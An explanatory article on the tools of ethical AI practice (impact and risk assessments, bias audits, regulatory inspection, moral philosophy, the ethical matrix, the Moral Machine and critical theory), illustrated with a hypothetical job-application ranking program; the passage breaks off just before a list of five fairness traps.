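# Tools of ethical AI practice: moral philosophy, critical theory, principles, risk and impact assessments, bias audits and external scrutiny

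## What the tools are and how they differ

The tools of ethical AI practice are methods for finding out whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system is ethically acceptable, and for changing it if it is not. An AI system is software that infers from the data it receives how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. The tools' users are mostly people who build, buy or regulate such software, along with researchers and journalists who investigate it. They have applied the tools most intensively to systems that decide, or help officials and managers decide, who gets a job interview, a welfare payment, medical treatment or bail. Some of the tools are as old as moral philosophy, while others developed in the last ten years or so from methods borrowed from environmental planning, accounting and experimental social science.

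In a hypothetical case, a software firm sells a program that ranks job applications, and an employer uses it on a thousand applications for a customer-service post. The program scores each application by comparing it with the records of people the employer hired in the past, then ranks the applications by score. Recruiters read the top fifty. The software firm is the *provider*, the organisation that builds or sells the system, and the employer is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it on people.

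### From statements of values to methods

Suppose that both firms have promised to treat applicants fairly. An engineer cannot tell from the promise which data to leave out of the score, and a recruiter cannot tell whether to read the fifty-first application. Much of AI ethics had this problem by the end of the 2010s. *From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019) reported that companies such as Google and IBM, governments and academic groups had in three years published more than 70 documents recommending ethical principles for AI. The latest was a set of principles from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which 42 states agreed to adopt in May 2019. The documents had much in common, but very few explained how to build a system that followed their principles. Developers found the abstractions of little use in their daily work, and in a 2019 survey by Miller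 and Coldicott, 79% of tech workers said they would like practical resources for ethical questions. Morley and colleagues called for a second phase of AI ethics that would work out how to put the principles into practice.

Turning a value into steps, measurements or duties that someone can carry out and check is usually called *operationalising* it. For example, one debatable way to operationalise "We treat applicants fairly" is to have an analyst compare the share of women and of men who reach the top fifty each month, and report any gap to the head of recruitment.

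Early attempts at ethical AI tools came from computer scientists, who produced mathematical definitions of fairness and software for testing them. Proposals for impact assessments, audits and standards followed, according to Ayling and Chapman's *Putting AI ethics to work* (2021). Of 169 documents on AI ethics that they collected in 2019 and 2020, only 39 offered a practical tool that an organisation could apply. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues later assembled 226 tools in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (2025). The two searches used different criteria, so the numbers do not measure growth, but many tools were clearly available by 2025. Kuehnert and colleagues also distinguish frameworks, which set out what to aim at and why, from tools, which give concrete steps for getting there.

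### The methods

Judging the ranking program requires a standard, which could come from moral philosophy, critical theory or ethical principles. Moral philosophy offers theories of what makes actions right or wrong, and ways of applying them to particular cases. Critical theory examines how power and domination work in society, with the aim of reducing them. A critical theorist would start with the relation between the employer and the people looking for work, and might not consider the software until much later. Ethical principles are short statements of value, such as fairness or transparency, that an organisation adopts and must then translate into requirements.

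The remaining methods are procedures for investigating a system. In a *risk assessment*, someone lists what could go wrong, rates how likely and severe each harm is, and decides what to do about it. An *impact assessment* is a documented study of a system's consequences for the people it affects. It begins before the system is in use, and duties follow from its result. The two methods are similar. *AI assurance?* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies data and AI, distinguishes them by what the assessor looks for. In its account, a risk assessor looks for the likelihood of harmful outcomes, while an impact assessor looks for effects on people and society, including good ones.

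A *bias audit* is a targeted test of whether a system's outputs or errors differ between groups of people. An *impact evaluation* is a study of how a system has affected people since it came into use. A *regulatory inspection* is a broad check of whether a system and the organisation around it comply with the law, carried out by a public authority with legal powers of access. Consulting the people affected is another method, though it usually happens as part of one of the others. For example, applicants might help list the risks or comment on a draft impact assessment.

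### When, by whom, and with what result

Before the ranking program goes live, an assessor has to work from plans, test data and forecasts. After launch, the assessor can study real applicants and outcomes, but changing the system costs more. Ayling and Chapman place impact assessment before launch and audit after it, though they note that the documents they read often use the terms loosely or interchangeably.

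In practice, the stages at which these tools are used also overlap. The *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, a 2023 catalogue from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), lists impact assessment from the first scoping of a project into live operation. It lists bias audits from the development stage, since a provider can run test applications through a program before selling it. Only impact evaluation has to wait until the system is running.

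Assessments also differ in who carries them out. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) uses a threefold division that is now common. First-party assessments are done by an organisation's own staff, second-party assessments by a contractor it hires, and third-party assessments by outsiders with no contractual relationship to it, such as university researchers, newspapers, campaign groups or regulators. The labels are easy to get wrong. Pymetrics, which sells software for screening job candidates, engaged researchers to examine its code and test the software on deliberately biased data, and marketed the study as a third-party audit. By this definition, the audit was second-party, because pymetrics had paid for it and several of its employees were co-authors.

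Other professions define first-, second- and third-party audits differently. The international standards body ISO, in its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2018), classes an audit that a contractor performs on an organisation's behalf as first-party. A second-party audit is done by someone with an interest in the organisation, typically a customer, so ISO would class the visit as second-party if the employer in the example sent its own people to check the software firm. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, use "third-party" for anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which appears to include a paid contractor. Readers therefore can't tell who paid the auditor from the phrase "independent third-party audit" on a vendor's website.

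The methods also differ in whether they produce a judgement, a document or a measurement. Moral philosophy and critical theory produce reasoned judgements that another person can dispute. An inspector also reaches a judgement about compliance with the law. Principles, risk assessments and impact assessments normally produce a document. Bias audits and impact evaluations produce measurements, such as the gap between two groups' selection rates or the change in who gets hired. The categories are not entirely separate, since a risk assessor may score a danger as "4 out of 5", which looks like a measurement but is an estimate of something that has not happened yet.

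### The fourfold scheme of 2020

By 2020, the terms "algorithm audit" and "algorithmic impact assessment" dominated policy discussion, but people from different fields used them to mean different things. *Examining the Black Box* (2020), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the charity DataKind UK, tried to clarify them. It divides each term into two approaches and traces each of the four to an older practice.

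The scheme classes both the bias audit and the regulatory inspection as types of "algorithm audit". The bias audit descends from social science audit studies, field experiments in which researchers test for discrimination by taking part in the process themselves, for example by sending employers identical applications under different names. The auditor needs a specific hypothesis and compares a system's inputs with its outputs, usually without seeing the code. Researchers, investigative journalists and data scientists typically carry out these audits, usually on systems already in use. In the scheme's example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran photographs of faces through three companies' gender classification software and compared the errors by gender and skin type.

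Regulatory inspection comes from auditing in other regulated fields, especially finance. The inspector checks a whole system against a body of rules, which requires the organisation's cooperation or the legal power to compel it. The evidence may include code, data, documents, interviews with developers and users, and how staff work with the system. An inspection may include a bias audit. The bias audit of a ranking program could examine only the scores, but an inspector would also want to know whether recruiters ever look below the fiftieth name. In the scheme, the inspectors are regulators, or auditing and compliance professionals who work with the developers.

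The term "algorithmic impact assessment" covers two approaches that differ mainly in timing. The creators or commissioners of a system carry out an *algorithmic risk assessment* before launch, ideally with monitoring afterwards. As insiders, they can examine details that are not public. The models for this approach are environmental impact assessment, which goes back to American legislation of 1969–70, and the data protection impact assessments that European privacy law introduced. Researchers or policymakers carry out an *algorithmic impact evaluation* after launch, following the model of retrospective studies of a public policy's effects. For example, a Stanford study of a child welfare office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, compared cases from before and after the office began to use a program that scores the risk to children.

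The term "algorithmic risk assessment", one of the scheme's four names, can be confusing because it refers to an impact assessment as defined earlier, a study, begun before a system is used, of what it may do to people and society. The Ada Lovelace Institute's example is the Canadian government's online questionnaire, officially called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. A risk assessment in the ordinary sense is narrower, since the assessor looks only for harms. The British government's catalogue avoids this confusion by using "impact assessment" for the forecast of a system's effects and "impact evaluation" for the later review of them.

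The scheme describes who usually does what, and leaves room for other arrangements. For example, a company that builds a hiring system may run a bias audit on it before any outsider does. The technique is the same, but the audit is first-party. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) extends the scheme by sorting assessments by the assessor's independence as well as by timing and scope. It also adds types such as the sociotechnical audit, in which the auditor studies the technology together with the people, institutions and habits around it.

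### Two meanings of "audit"

Most of the confusion over the word "audit" comes from its two origins. In social science, an audit is a narrow experiment. Hartmann and colleagues note that government economists developed the original audit studies to detect racial discrimination in housing. A social scientist auditing the ranking program might submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. Even an excellent experiment of this kind might not cover the security of applicants' data, the accuracy of the provider's sales claims, or the treatment of disabled applicants.

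To an accountant, an audit is a full check of an organisation against a set of criteria. ISO's guidelines define it similarly, as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering evidence and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the organisation meets the criteria. An auditor of this kind would ask the employer for its written hiring rules, records of decisions and contract with the provider, and would test whether practice matched these documents. An employer that announces its software "has passed an audit" may mean either kind of examination.

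Two proposals published in January 2026 still use "audit" in nearly opposite ways. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies the word in the accountant's broad sense to the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI. The auditor would verify a company's specific claims and evaluate its systems and practices against standards. To do this, the auditor would have access to confidential information and would examine the whole organisation. Kim and colleagues reserve "audit" for an examination of a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment. They use "assurance" for the broader exercise, which also covers how the system is built and continues throughout its life. They take both terms from business accounting, where an auditor in the strict sense checks the accuracy of the records and an assurance provider also examines how the business produces them.

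### Eight questions about one program

The table applies each method to the program that ranks job applications. The timing is the usual one.

| Method | When | Result | Question about the ranking program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral philosophy | Before or after launch | Judgement | Is it right to let a program decide whose application a person reads, and what does the employer owe to those it turns away? |
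| Critical theory | Before or after launch | Judgement | Who gains power over whom when employers rank people by their likeness to past hires? |
| Ethical principles | Before launch | Document | What must the provider and the recruiters do to keep their promise of fairness? |
| Risk assessment | Before launch, then repeated | Document | What could go wrong, how likely and how severe is it, and what will the firms do about it? |
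| Impact assessment | Begun before launch | Document, with duties | How would the program change applicants' prospects, for better or worse, and what must the employer do as a result? |
| Bias audit | Mostly after launch | Measurement | Do women and men, or younger and older applicants, reach the top fifty at different rates? |
| Impact evaluation | After launch | Measurement | Who gets interviews and jobs now who did not before, and who no longer does? |
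| Regulatory inspection | Mostly after launch | Judgement | Do the program, the employer's records and the recruiters' conduct comply with the law? |

The answer to one question often helps answer another. Suppose the employer's impact assessment raises the worry that people returning from a long career break will rank low, because few past hires had taken one. A bias auditor can test this on a batch of applications. A year later, an inspector can read both the assessment and the test results, and ask the employer what it changed.

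## Moral philosophy as a working method

A bias auditor can tell an employer that women reach the top fifty of a ranking less often than men. Whether the ranking is wrong and what the employer should do instead are moral questions, which philosophers have methods for arguing about. On an AI project, a philosopher mostly clarifies what colleagues mean by words such as "fair", separates disputes about facts from disputes about values, and invents cases to test proposed rules, rather than choosing between the theories of Kant and Mill. When two beliefs conflict, the philosopher tries to work out which one to revise.

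### Theories as sources of questions

Moral theories serve this work mainly as a source of questions. *Consequentialists* hold that the right action is the one with the best results overall. Utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, measure results in well-being. They would have a team ask who will be better or worse off with the ranking program than with the available alternatives, and by how much.

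*Duty-based ethics*, or deontology, holds that some ways of treating people are wrong even when the results are good. Its followers would ask whether the employer is using applicants merely as a means, and whether it could give each rejected applicant a reason that respects them as a person. *Virtue ethics* starts from character, so its followers would ask what an honest and fair-minded recruiter would do, and what habits recruiters will form if they rely on the program every day.

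*Contractualists* look for rules that people would agree to under fair conditions. The American philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing rules behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position in society they would hold. A team could ask which ranking rule its members would accept if they did not know whether they would be the employer, an applicant who lives next door or one who lives two bus rides away.

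The theories often agree, but a team cannot simply pick one and calculate. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) uses a runaway trolley to show how they can disagree. The trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Utilitarians say we must divert it, and some deontologists say we must not. A strict egalitarian should presumably toss a coin, to give all six people the same chance of survival.

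### Reflective equilibrium

Many philosophers deal with such conflicts using a method that Rawls named *reflective equilibrium*. They go back and forth between general principles and judgements about cases, revising both until they fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, and notes that far more philosophers use it than formally endorse it.

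The starting material is a set of *considered judgements*. Rawls wanted these to come from people who are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and do not stand to gain or lose from the answer. He also set aside judgements held with little confidence. Some philosophers think this excludes too much. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who feels a faint pull towards equality. Leaving out the judgements he is unsure of would remove the ones that might have changed his mind.

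The next step is to propose principles that would explain the judgements and extend them to new cases. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, one of them has to change, and the method does not specify in advance which. A person may revise the principle if they are firmly convinced of the judgement, or may give up even a firm conviction if the principle explains many other judgements.

In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, a person only brings their existing opinions into line with one another, so a consistent bigot could reach it easily. Rawls favoured a *wide* version, which Norman Daniels developed further. It requires people to consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics. Daniels added that these background theories need some independent support. If someone's only reason for believing a theory is the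 moral judgement they want to defend with it, the theory gives that judgement no further support.

Critics reply that a coherent set of beliefs may still be false. There is also evidence that training does not protect people from error. A 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, cited in the encyclopedia, found that the order and wording of cases swayed professional philosophers, and that expertise did not reduce the effect. Defenders answer that a person using the wide method can take such findings into account and correct for them. This seems right, though it depends on the person remembering to do so.

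### May an employer rank applicants by their commute?

Suppose the employer wants to rank applicants for its customer-service post by how long they are likely to stay, and predicts this from how far they live from work. Around 2013, Xerox was hiring call-centre staff with help from Evolv, a firm that analysed work histories. The Dish's *Data-Driven HR* (2013) reported that employees living within 10 minutes of the office might be 20% more likely to stay six months than those living 45 minutes or more away.

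Accounts conflict on whether Xerox considered commuting distance in hiring. MIT Technology Review's *The Machine Readable Workforce* (2013) described a short commute as "a must", because people who quit early do not repay the cost of their training. According to Planetizen's *Drive Till You Disqualify*, Xerox said it did not use distance because doing so could discriminate against people from poorer minority neighbourhoods, which may lie further from business centres.

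The employer's team starts with its considered judgements. The head of recruitment, whose bonus depends on low staff turnover, should not supply them alone. After some discussion, the team is confident of three things:

- The employer may prefer someone who means to stay over someone who plans to leave in a month.
- It may ask whether an applicant can be at work by 6 a.m.
- It may not reject a woman because a program predicts that she will have a child and leave, however accurate the prediction.

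One team member proposes the principle that an employer may use anything that predicts how long an applicant will stay. This would allow ranking by distance, but also the pregnancy prediction. The team is more confident that using the pregnancy prediction is wrong than that the principle is right, so it drops the principle. Another member suggests that employers should use only facts within an applicant's control. That would forbid favouring an applicant for a customer-service job because they grew up speaking two languages, which nobody on the team thinks is wrong.

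A third and better proposal is that an employer may select for the ability to do the job. It may use other predictors of success only if they do not deepen a disadvantage that some group already bears unfairly, or if the employer has no less harmful way to meet the same need. This rules out using the pregnancy prediction, because the employer can arrange cover. A duty-based ethicist might object that using the prediction would be just as wrong at a tiny firm that could find no cover. The team could respond by barring some grounds absolutely, much as discrimination law does.

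It is usually legal to reject job applicants for a long commute, but Business Management Daily's *Commuting distance* notes that doing so may stand in for illegal discrimination by race or national origin. The article reports on a University of Notre Dame study of hiring in Washington, D.C., for jobs that required only a high school education. Low-paid jobs there cluster in a few high-income neighbourhoods, away from where most poor residents live. Esri, a mapping-software company, reports that applicants in the experiment who lived five or six miles further away received a third fewer callbacks.

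The wealth of an applicant's neighbourhood made little difference to callbacks, so the employers were apparently worried about reliability rather than deliberately avoiding the poor. A team member who objected to the use of distance only because she thought it disguised class prejudice must now either drop the objection or decide that a rule may be unfair to poor applicants even if nobody intends it to be. If she decides the latter, she needs evidence about housing and transport to show that the disadvantage is real and unfair. Under Daniels's test, she cannot use her dislike of the ranking both as the judgment to be justified and as the evidence for it.

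The team should also ask how much the prediction is worth. If 50 out of 100 distant recruits would stay six months, and nearby recruits are 20% more likely to stay, then 60 out of 100 nearby recruits would stay. By hiring the nearby recruits instead, the employer gains ten people who stay, but fifty distant recruits who would have stayed lose their chance of the job.

The employer could keep staff in less harmful ways, such as stating the shift times in the advertisement, asking every applicant whether they can work them, and helping with fares. On this reasoning, it should not rank applicants by distance, at least for this post. The case is different for an emergency repair technician who must reach any site in the city within thirty minutes, because living nearby is part of being able to do the job. Anyone who first thought that an address is never relevant would have to revise that view.

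A libertarian could challenge this conclusion by rejecting the team's principle, on the grounds that employers owe applicants nothing for disadvantages the employers did not create. More data on staff turnover would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about what employers are responsible for.

### The ethical matrix

Few development teams will argue at such length, and many have no philosopher. The *ethical matrix* is a simpler aid, which the bioethicist Ben Mepham introduced in 1994 for decisions about food and farming. Mepham, Kaiser and colleagues (2006), in *Ethical Matrix Manual*, describe a grid with a row for each group that a technology affects and a column for each of three principles. Respect for wellbeing represents utilitarian concerns, respect for autonomy represents duty-based ones, and respect for fairness draws on Rawls. Each cell states what it would mean to respect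 that principle for that group. A matrix for the commuting case might look like this:

| | Wellbeing | Autonomy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Staff who stay long enough to repay their training | Freedom to choose its staff | The same hiring rules as its competitors |
| Nearby applicants | A steady income | A free choice of employer | Selection on ability |
| Distant applicants | Pay that outweighs the cost of travel | Their own decision about how far to travel | An equal chance, wherever they can afford to live |
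| Current staff | A bearable workload when colleagues leave | A say in shift patterns | An even share of training duties |

Users then compare the present situation with the proposed one. Some score each cell from −2 to +2, so ranking by distance might get +1 for the employer's wellbeing and −2 for fairness to distant applicants. Mepham and colleagues warn that adding up the scores would be a serious misuse of the matrix. The numbers are shorthand for "quite" and "very", the cells do not carry equal weight, and a duty not to harm may outweigh a duty to do good. A proposal that improves on the present situation may still be unacceptable if a third option is better than both.

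The method has since been used in algorithm auditing. O'Neil (2023), in *Dealing with High Impact AI*, a statement for a US Senate forum, explains how her auditing company uses it. The auditors fix a specific use of the system and ask each affected group how the system could fail or succeed from their point of view. They then measure the concerns and decide which are most urgent. They start from concerns that people raise, whereas Mepham's standard grid supplies the principles in advance.

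Schroeder and Palmer, in *Technology assessment and the 'ethical matrix'*, found the matrix helpful for gathering facts but much less helpful for weighing the ethical problems it uncovers. In the commuting case, the matrix would bring the distant applicants to the team's attention, but the team would still have to argue about how much those applicants' claim counts.

### Ethicists on the development team

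Another approach, called "embedded ethics", is to have an ethicist work alongside the engineers. *Reflections on Putting AI Ethics into Practice* points out that the term can also mean teaching ethics within engineering courses. *Embedded ethics*, a proposal for medical AI, uses it to mean regular exchanges between ethicists and developers throughout a project, so that they can deal with problems while the design can still change.

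*Embedded Ethics in Practice* (Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account, describing seven health-AI projects that began after a 2019 pilot at the Technical University of Munich. The embedded researchers attended team meetings, observed work in laboratories and clinics, interviewed colleagues and patients' representatives, and ran workshops. In a project on brain implants, they concluded from their observations that the trials needed exit plans, covering matters such as who maintains an implant after a trial ends. In another, which was building software to advise on ethical dilemmas in hospitals, they argued that the program should consider a patient's quality of life after treatment as well as life expectancy. A third team tested software for spotting abnormalities in chest X-rays and found that it put older women at a particular disadvantage, which separate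 checks by sex and by age could have understated.

These findings are useful, but they come from the people who did the embedding, and there was no comparison group. The engineers might have found some of the problems themselves. Willem et al. also report that technical colleagues often wanted the embedded researcher to act as an outside ethics board. Willem et al. recommend at least one full-time post for the length of a project, which many projects cannot afford.

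In focus groups reported in *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers* (2026), medical AI developers proposed putting bioethicists on research teams, which suggests that some would welcome the help. In *Machine learning for precision medicine* (2026), developers who imagined themselves as patients became more aware of the people their design choices affected, though this awareness may not lead to better products. An ethicist paid by the team may also find it hard to criticise the project. *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design* therefore recommends that ethicists ideally not be direct employees, partly to avoid "ethics washing", where a firm uses ethicists mainly to look responsible.

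### The Moral Machine

Researchers could ask millions of people what they think instead of relying on a few ethicists. The largest attempt was the Moral Machine, a website that opened in 2016 and showed visitors a driverless car about to crash, then had them choose which of two groups it should spare. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

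Each session had 13 dilemmas. The researchers varied nine factors, including the number of characters, their age, sex and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. This let them estimate how much each factor changed a character's chance of being spared, averaged over the other factors. Users most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones. Users also favoured women, fit people and those of high status, though less strongly.

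The 130 countries with at least 100 respondents fell into three broad clusters. The preference for the young was weaker in an "Eastern" cluster that included Japan and Indonesia, and stronger in a "Southern" one that included much of Latin America. In countries with greater economic inequality, people treated rich and poor characters less equally. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were self-selected and that the scenarios presented who would die with unrealistic certainty.

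Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that the apparent preference for unequal treatment came from the study design, which forced people to choose between two groups. With a revised design, they found much more support for treating people equally. Cosmos' *How morally egalitarian are we?* describes the original team's objection that Bigman and Gray's wording made equality sound attractive, since "treat everyone equally" could also be worded as "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". The original team also released data from sliders that let users adjust the importance of each factor, and these data again pointed to unequal treatment. However, the sliders started at positions that reflected each user's earlier choices, which may have encouraged people to leave them there. The public's view evidently depends a good deal on how the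 question is asked.

Even a perfect survey would leave open whether cars should follow the majority. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) reports that, according to Awad, the experiment was originally meant to be purely descriptive. Yet Awad and some of his colleagues on the experiment also co-wrote a proposal to use the data to automate decisions. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines a method in which a computer infers how much weight each participant gives to each factor, averages the weights, and picks the option with the highest score. Suppose 70% of people give youth a weight of +1 and 30% give it −1. The average is +0.4, so whenever age alone distinguishes two groups, the car spares the younger one and the 30% never get their way.

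*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) makes the more basic objection that people's preferences are facts, and that it is doubtful whether any method of adding up facts can show what ought to happen. The philosopher John Harris went further and called the experiment "useless". Savulescu and colleagues take a middle position. They point out that moral theories also rest partly on intuitions, usually those of a few philosophers, and that in a democracy public support counts in favour of a policy. But they would ignore a preference for saving one's own ethnic group, however popular. Awad and colleagues themselves say that policymakers need not follow public opinion. Germany's 2017 rules for automated driving forbid distinctions by age, which goes against one of the strongest preferences in the data.

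The same dispute has reappeared with language models. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on 10,000 driving dilemmas and measured how far their preferences were from the human averages of 2018. A model can be close to those averages, and so agree with the website's visitors, without judging well. Other researchers have turned to reflective equilibrium, as in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025). *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) accepts the method as an analogy for reconciling moral aims in training, but warns against equating the two. An optimiser works toward an objective that someone has already specified, while a person seeking reflective equilibrium may revise the objective.

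### Whose morality?

Reasonable people will still disagree after careful reflection, so even if a development team reaches reflective equilibrium, it is unclear why its conclusions should bind everyone its system affects. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral views can endorse, without first settling which view is true. He considered looking for principles that different traditions already share (such as human rights), choosing principles behind a veil of ignorance, and combining people's views democratically.

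Savulescu and colleagues set out a procedure of this kind and apply it to driverless cars. Policymakers first screen survey data for bias and for confusion about the question. They then test the remaining preferences against several serious moral theories, with deliberation among citizens where possible. Utilitarians and contractualists both support saving the greater number, and neither would give priority to women. Utilitarians would favour younger people because they have more life ahead of them, but a Kantian would reject this and any other distinction by personal characteristics.

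The procedure works best where the theories agree. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for cases where some theories support a widespread intuition and others reject it. Choosing a procedure also involves moral judgments, such as how much protection to give a minority or which theories to count as serious. Even so, people have more reason to accept a policy that several traditions can support than one that only its designers find convincing.

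### Ideals in an unjust world

Sina Fazelpour and Zachary Lipton argued in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-Ideal Perspective* (2020) that researchers working on fair algorithms often start from a picture of a just world, measure how far the real one falls short, and tell designers to shrink the gap. This approach can go wrong if designers do not ask how the gap arose, who is responsible for closing it, and what their intervention will do in practice.

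In a perfectly just city, people might live far from work only because they preferred to, and an employer that ignored home addresses would treat nobody unjustly. In a segregated city, an employer that deleted addresses from every file could be unable to see that its other criteria still exclude people from the poorer districts. A better rule for that employer might be to leave addresses out of the ranking but use them to check the results.

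A defender of ideals can reply that nobody could recognise segregation as unjust without some idea of what justice requires. Wide reflective equilibrium also leaves room for history and social science, so the objection does not defeat the method, but it does count against a team that reasons about imaginary applicants and never looks at a map of the city. In the commuting case, such a team would need to know why the distant applicants live where they do, whether the buses run before a 6 a.m. shift, and whether the employer, the bus company or the city can best change that.

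## Critical theory and what it asks of AI systems

Critical theorists ask why people put up with the power that others hold over them, and how they might get free of it. Faced with a program that ranks job applications, they would ask what entitles the employer to set the terms on which people find work, and why nearly everyone involved, including the applicants, regards those terms as normal. If the employer learned why some applicants live far away but concluded that the housing market was none of its business, critical theorists would dispute that conclusion.

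### From Horkheimer to immanent critique

In its narrow sense, "critical theory" means the work of the Frankfurt School, a line of philosophers and social scientists that began in the 1930s at the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt. Max Horkheimer, the institute's director, set out the idea in a 1937 essay that contrasted it with "traditional" theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Theory (Frankfurt School)* (2023) explains that traditional theorists take the existing social order as given and look for facts and regularities in it, much as a physicist would. Horkheimer saw some value in their findings, but objected that these theorists borrowed their categories from that order without examining them, and so helped to keep it in place.

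A psychologist who works out which traits predict that call-centre staff will stay is doing traditional theory in this sense. The psychologist takes the employer's idea of a good employee and measures it. A critical theorist would also ask why so many people leave call centres, who decided that leaving is a defect in the worker, and who is paying for the research. Horkheimer wanted the answers to help people change their situation. His stated goal was "emancipation from slavery", by which he meant an end to every form of domination.

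Horkheimer and his colleague Theodor Adorno later argued that *instrumental reason*, or reasoning about the best means to an end, had crowded out reasoning about which ends are worth having. Jürgen Habermas, the leading figure of the school's second generation, described a technocratic ideology in which people treat questions about how they want to live as technical problems. For example, whether an employer should favour people who resemble its past staff is a question about how to live together, even though picking fifty applications out of a thousand is a technical problem.

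These theorists define *ideology* as a set of beliefs that distorts people's view of society, helps maintain domination, and grows out of the conditions it hides. The belief that the ranking program simply finds the best people could fit all three parts. It is inaccurate, because the program finds people who resemble past hires. It protects the arrangement, because applicants who believe it will blame themselves when they fail. And it arises from the arrangement, because applicants see only a rejection email and recruiters see only the fifty applications at the top, so the belief can spread without anyone lying.

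Frankfurt School theorists mostly criticise ideologies through *immanent critique*. The critic looks for contradictions between what an institution does and its own standards, including standards its members rely on without stating them. Suppose an employer says it hires on merit, but most of its past staff got their jobs through friends. A program trained on their records partly ranks applicants by how closely they resemble people hired that way. Applying the program more carefully would not fix this. The employer has to change how it selects people or admit that it meant something else by merit.

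Defenders of the method argue that this kind of criticism applies even to an employer that professes very little, because a practice such as hiring carries expectations whatever a particular firm says. For example, someone who invites applications implies that they will consider them.

### Feminist, critical race and decolonial theory

In a wider sense, critical theory includes work that grew out of social movements. The founders of the Frankfurt School wrote about capitalism, fascism and antisemitism, but largely neglected colonialism and the subordination of women. Feminist *standpoint* theorists hold that what people know depends partly on their social position, and that people subject to an arrangement often notice things its managers miss. A job applicant who has filled in two hundred online forms may notice that the forms reject anyone with a gap between jobs, and others can then check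 whether she is right.

Critical race theorists argue that racial exclusion shaped law and the state from the start, so they reject the idea that these are neutral institutions which happen to have treated some races badly. Postcolonial and decolonial theorists similarly argue that Europe's development depended on slavery and conquest. They therefore reject the story in which Europe leads the way to progress while everyone else catches up.

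Later members of the Frankfurt School, such as Habermas and Axel Honneth, thought that Western democracies had built real but incomplete freedom into their institutions. A critic who agreed would press the employer to extend its fair procedures to the people it overlooks. A critical race theorist might ask whether anyone designed those procedures to be fair.

### Is AI ethics itself a critical theory?

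The philosopher Rosalie Waelen argued in 2022 that AI ethics already resembles a critical theory and would improve if its practitioners treated it as one. Her argument has four premises:

1. Critical theorists diagnose how power works in a society and try to change it, so that people escape domination and gain more control over their lives.
2. Power takes several forms: a person's ability to do something, one person's hold over another, the influence of laws and institutions, and the shaping of people's own beliefs and wishes.
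3. The usual principles of AI ethics all concern power. Transparency and privacy give people the ability to know and control what happens to their data. Justice, responsibility and trustworthiness protect them from those with power over them.
4. AI ethicists also want to change society as well as describe it.

Waelen concludes that AI ethics is a critical theory whose subject is AI. The third premise is the weakest, because almost any rule that protects people can be restated in terms of power. Speed limits protect pedestrians from drivers, but that does not make the highway code a critical theory. Waelen grants that the principles of avoiding harm and doing good are less closely connected to power than the others.

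The conclusion also requires less of a critical theory than Horkheimer did. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Critical Theory*, derives three requirements from his definition: a critical theory must explain what is wrong with society, identify who could change it, and provide clear norms and achievable goals. A company's list of ethical principles may contain norms, but it will rarely explain why the harms occur or who could stop them.

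*Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) divides AI ethics into efforts to make AI systems compatible with ethics, work that treats ethics as part of a system's structure, and studies of AI from the standpoint of a particular moral framework. Critical theorists would most easily recognise their own work in the third.

Other writers concerned with power think the field lacks what Waelen finds in it. In a manifesto, Mühlhoff (2025) urges AI ethicists to "forge an alliance" with critical theories, which suggests that they don't yet have one. Asaro (2023), in *Politicizing Data*, sees weaknesses in examining power through an ethics of individual responsibility. Waelen herself complains that the principles don't address social and political context enough. Her argument is therefore more convincing as a proposal for AI ethics than as a description of it.

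The proposal is useful. In a *power analysis* of the ranking program, a team would ask whether rejected applicants can find out why they failed, what a recruiter can do to them, and whether they start changing their careers to suit the software. The team would also ask what happens if most employers in the city buy the same program. An error that would otherwise lose an applicant one job could then shut her out of a trade. Waelen's doctoral dissertation, *The power of computer vision*, applies a critical approach of this kind to software that analyses images and videos.

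### Five traps for fairness engineers

The best-known list of questions about an AI system's social setting comes from a neighbouring field. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, draw on science and technology studies, whose researchers observe how people make and use technology. They argue that fairness belongs to whole systems, such as hiring or criminal justice, and that engineers go wrong when they look for it in the software alone. Their main example is the pretrial risk score, which estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a crime if released before trial. They describe five traps:

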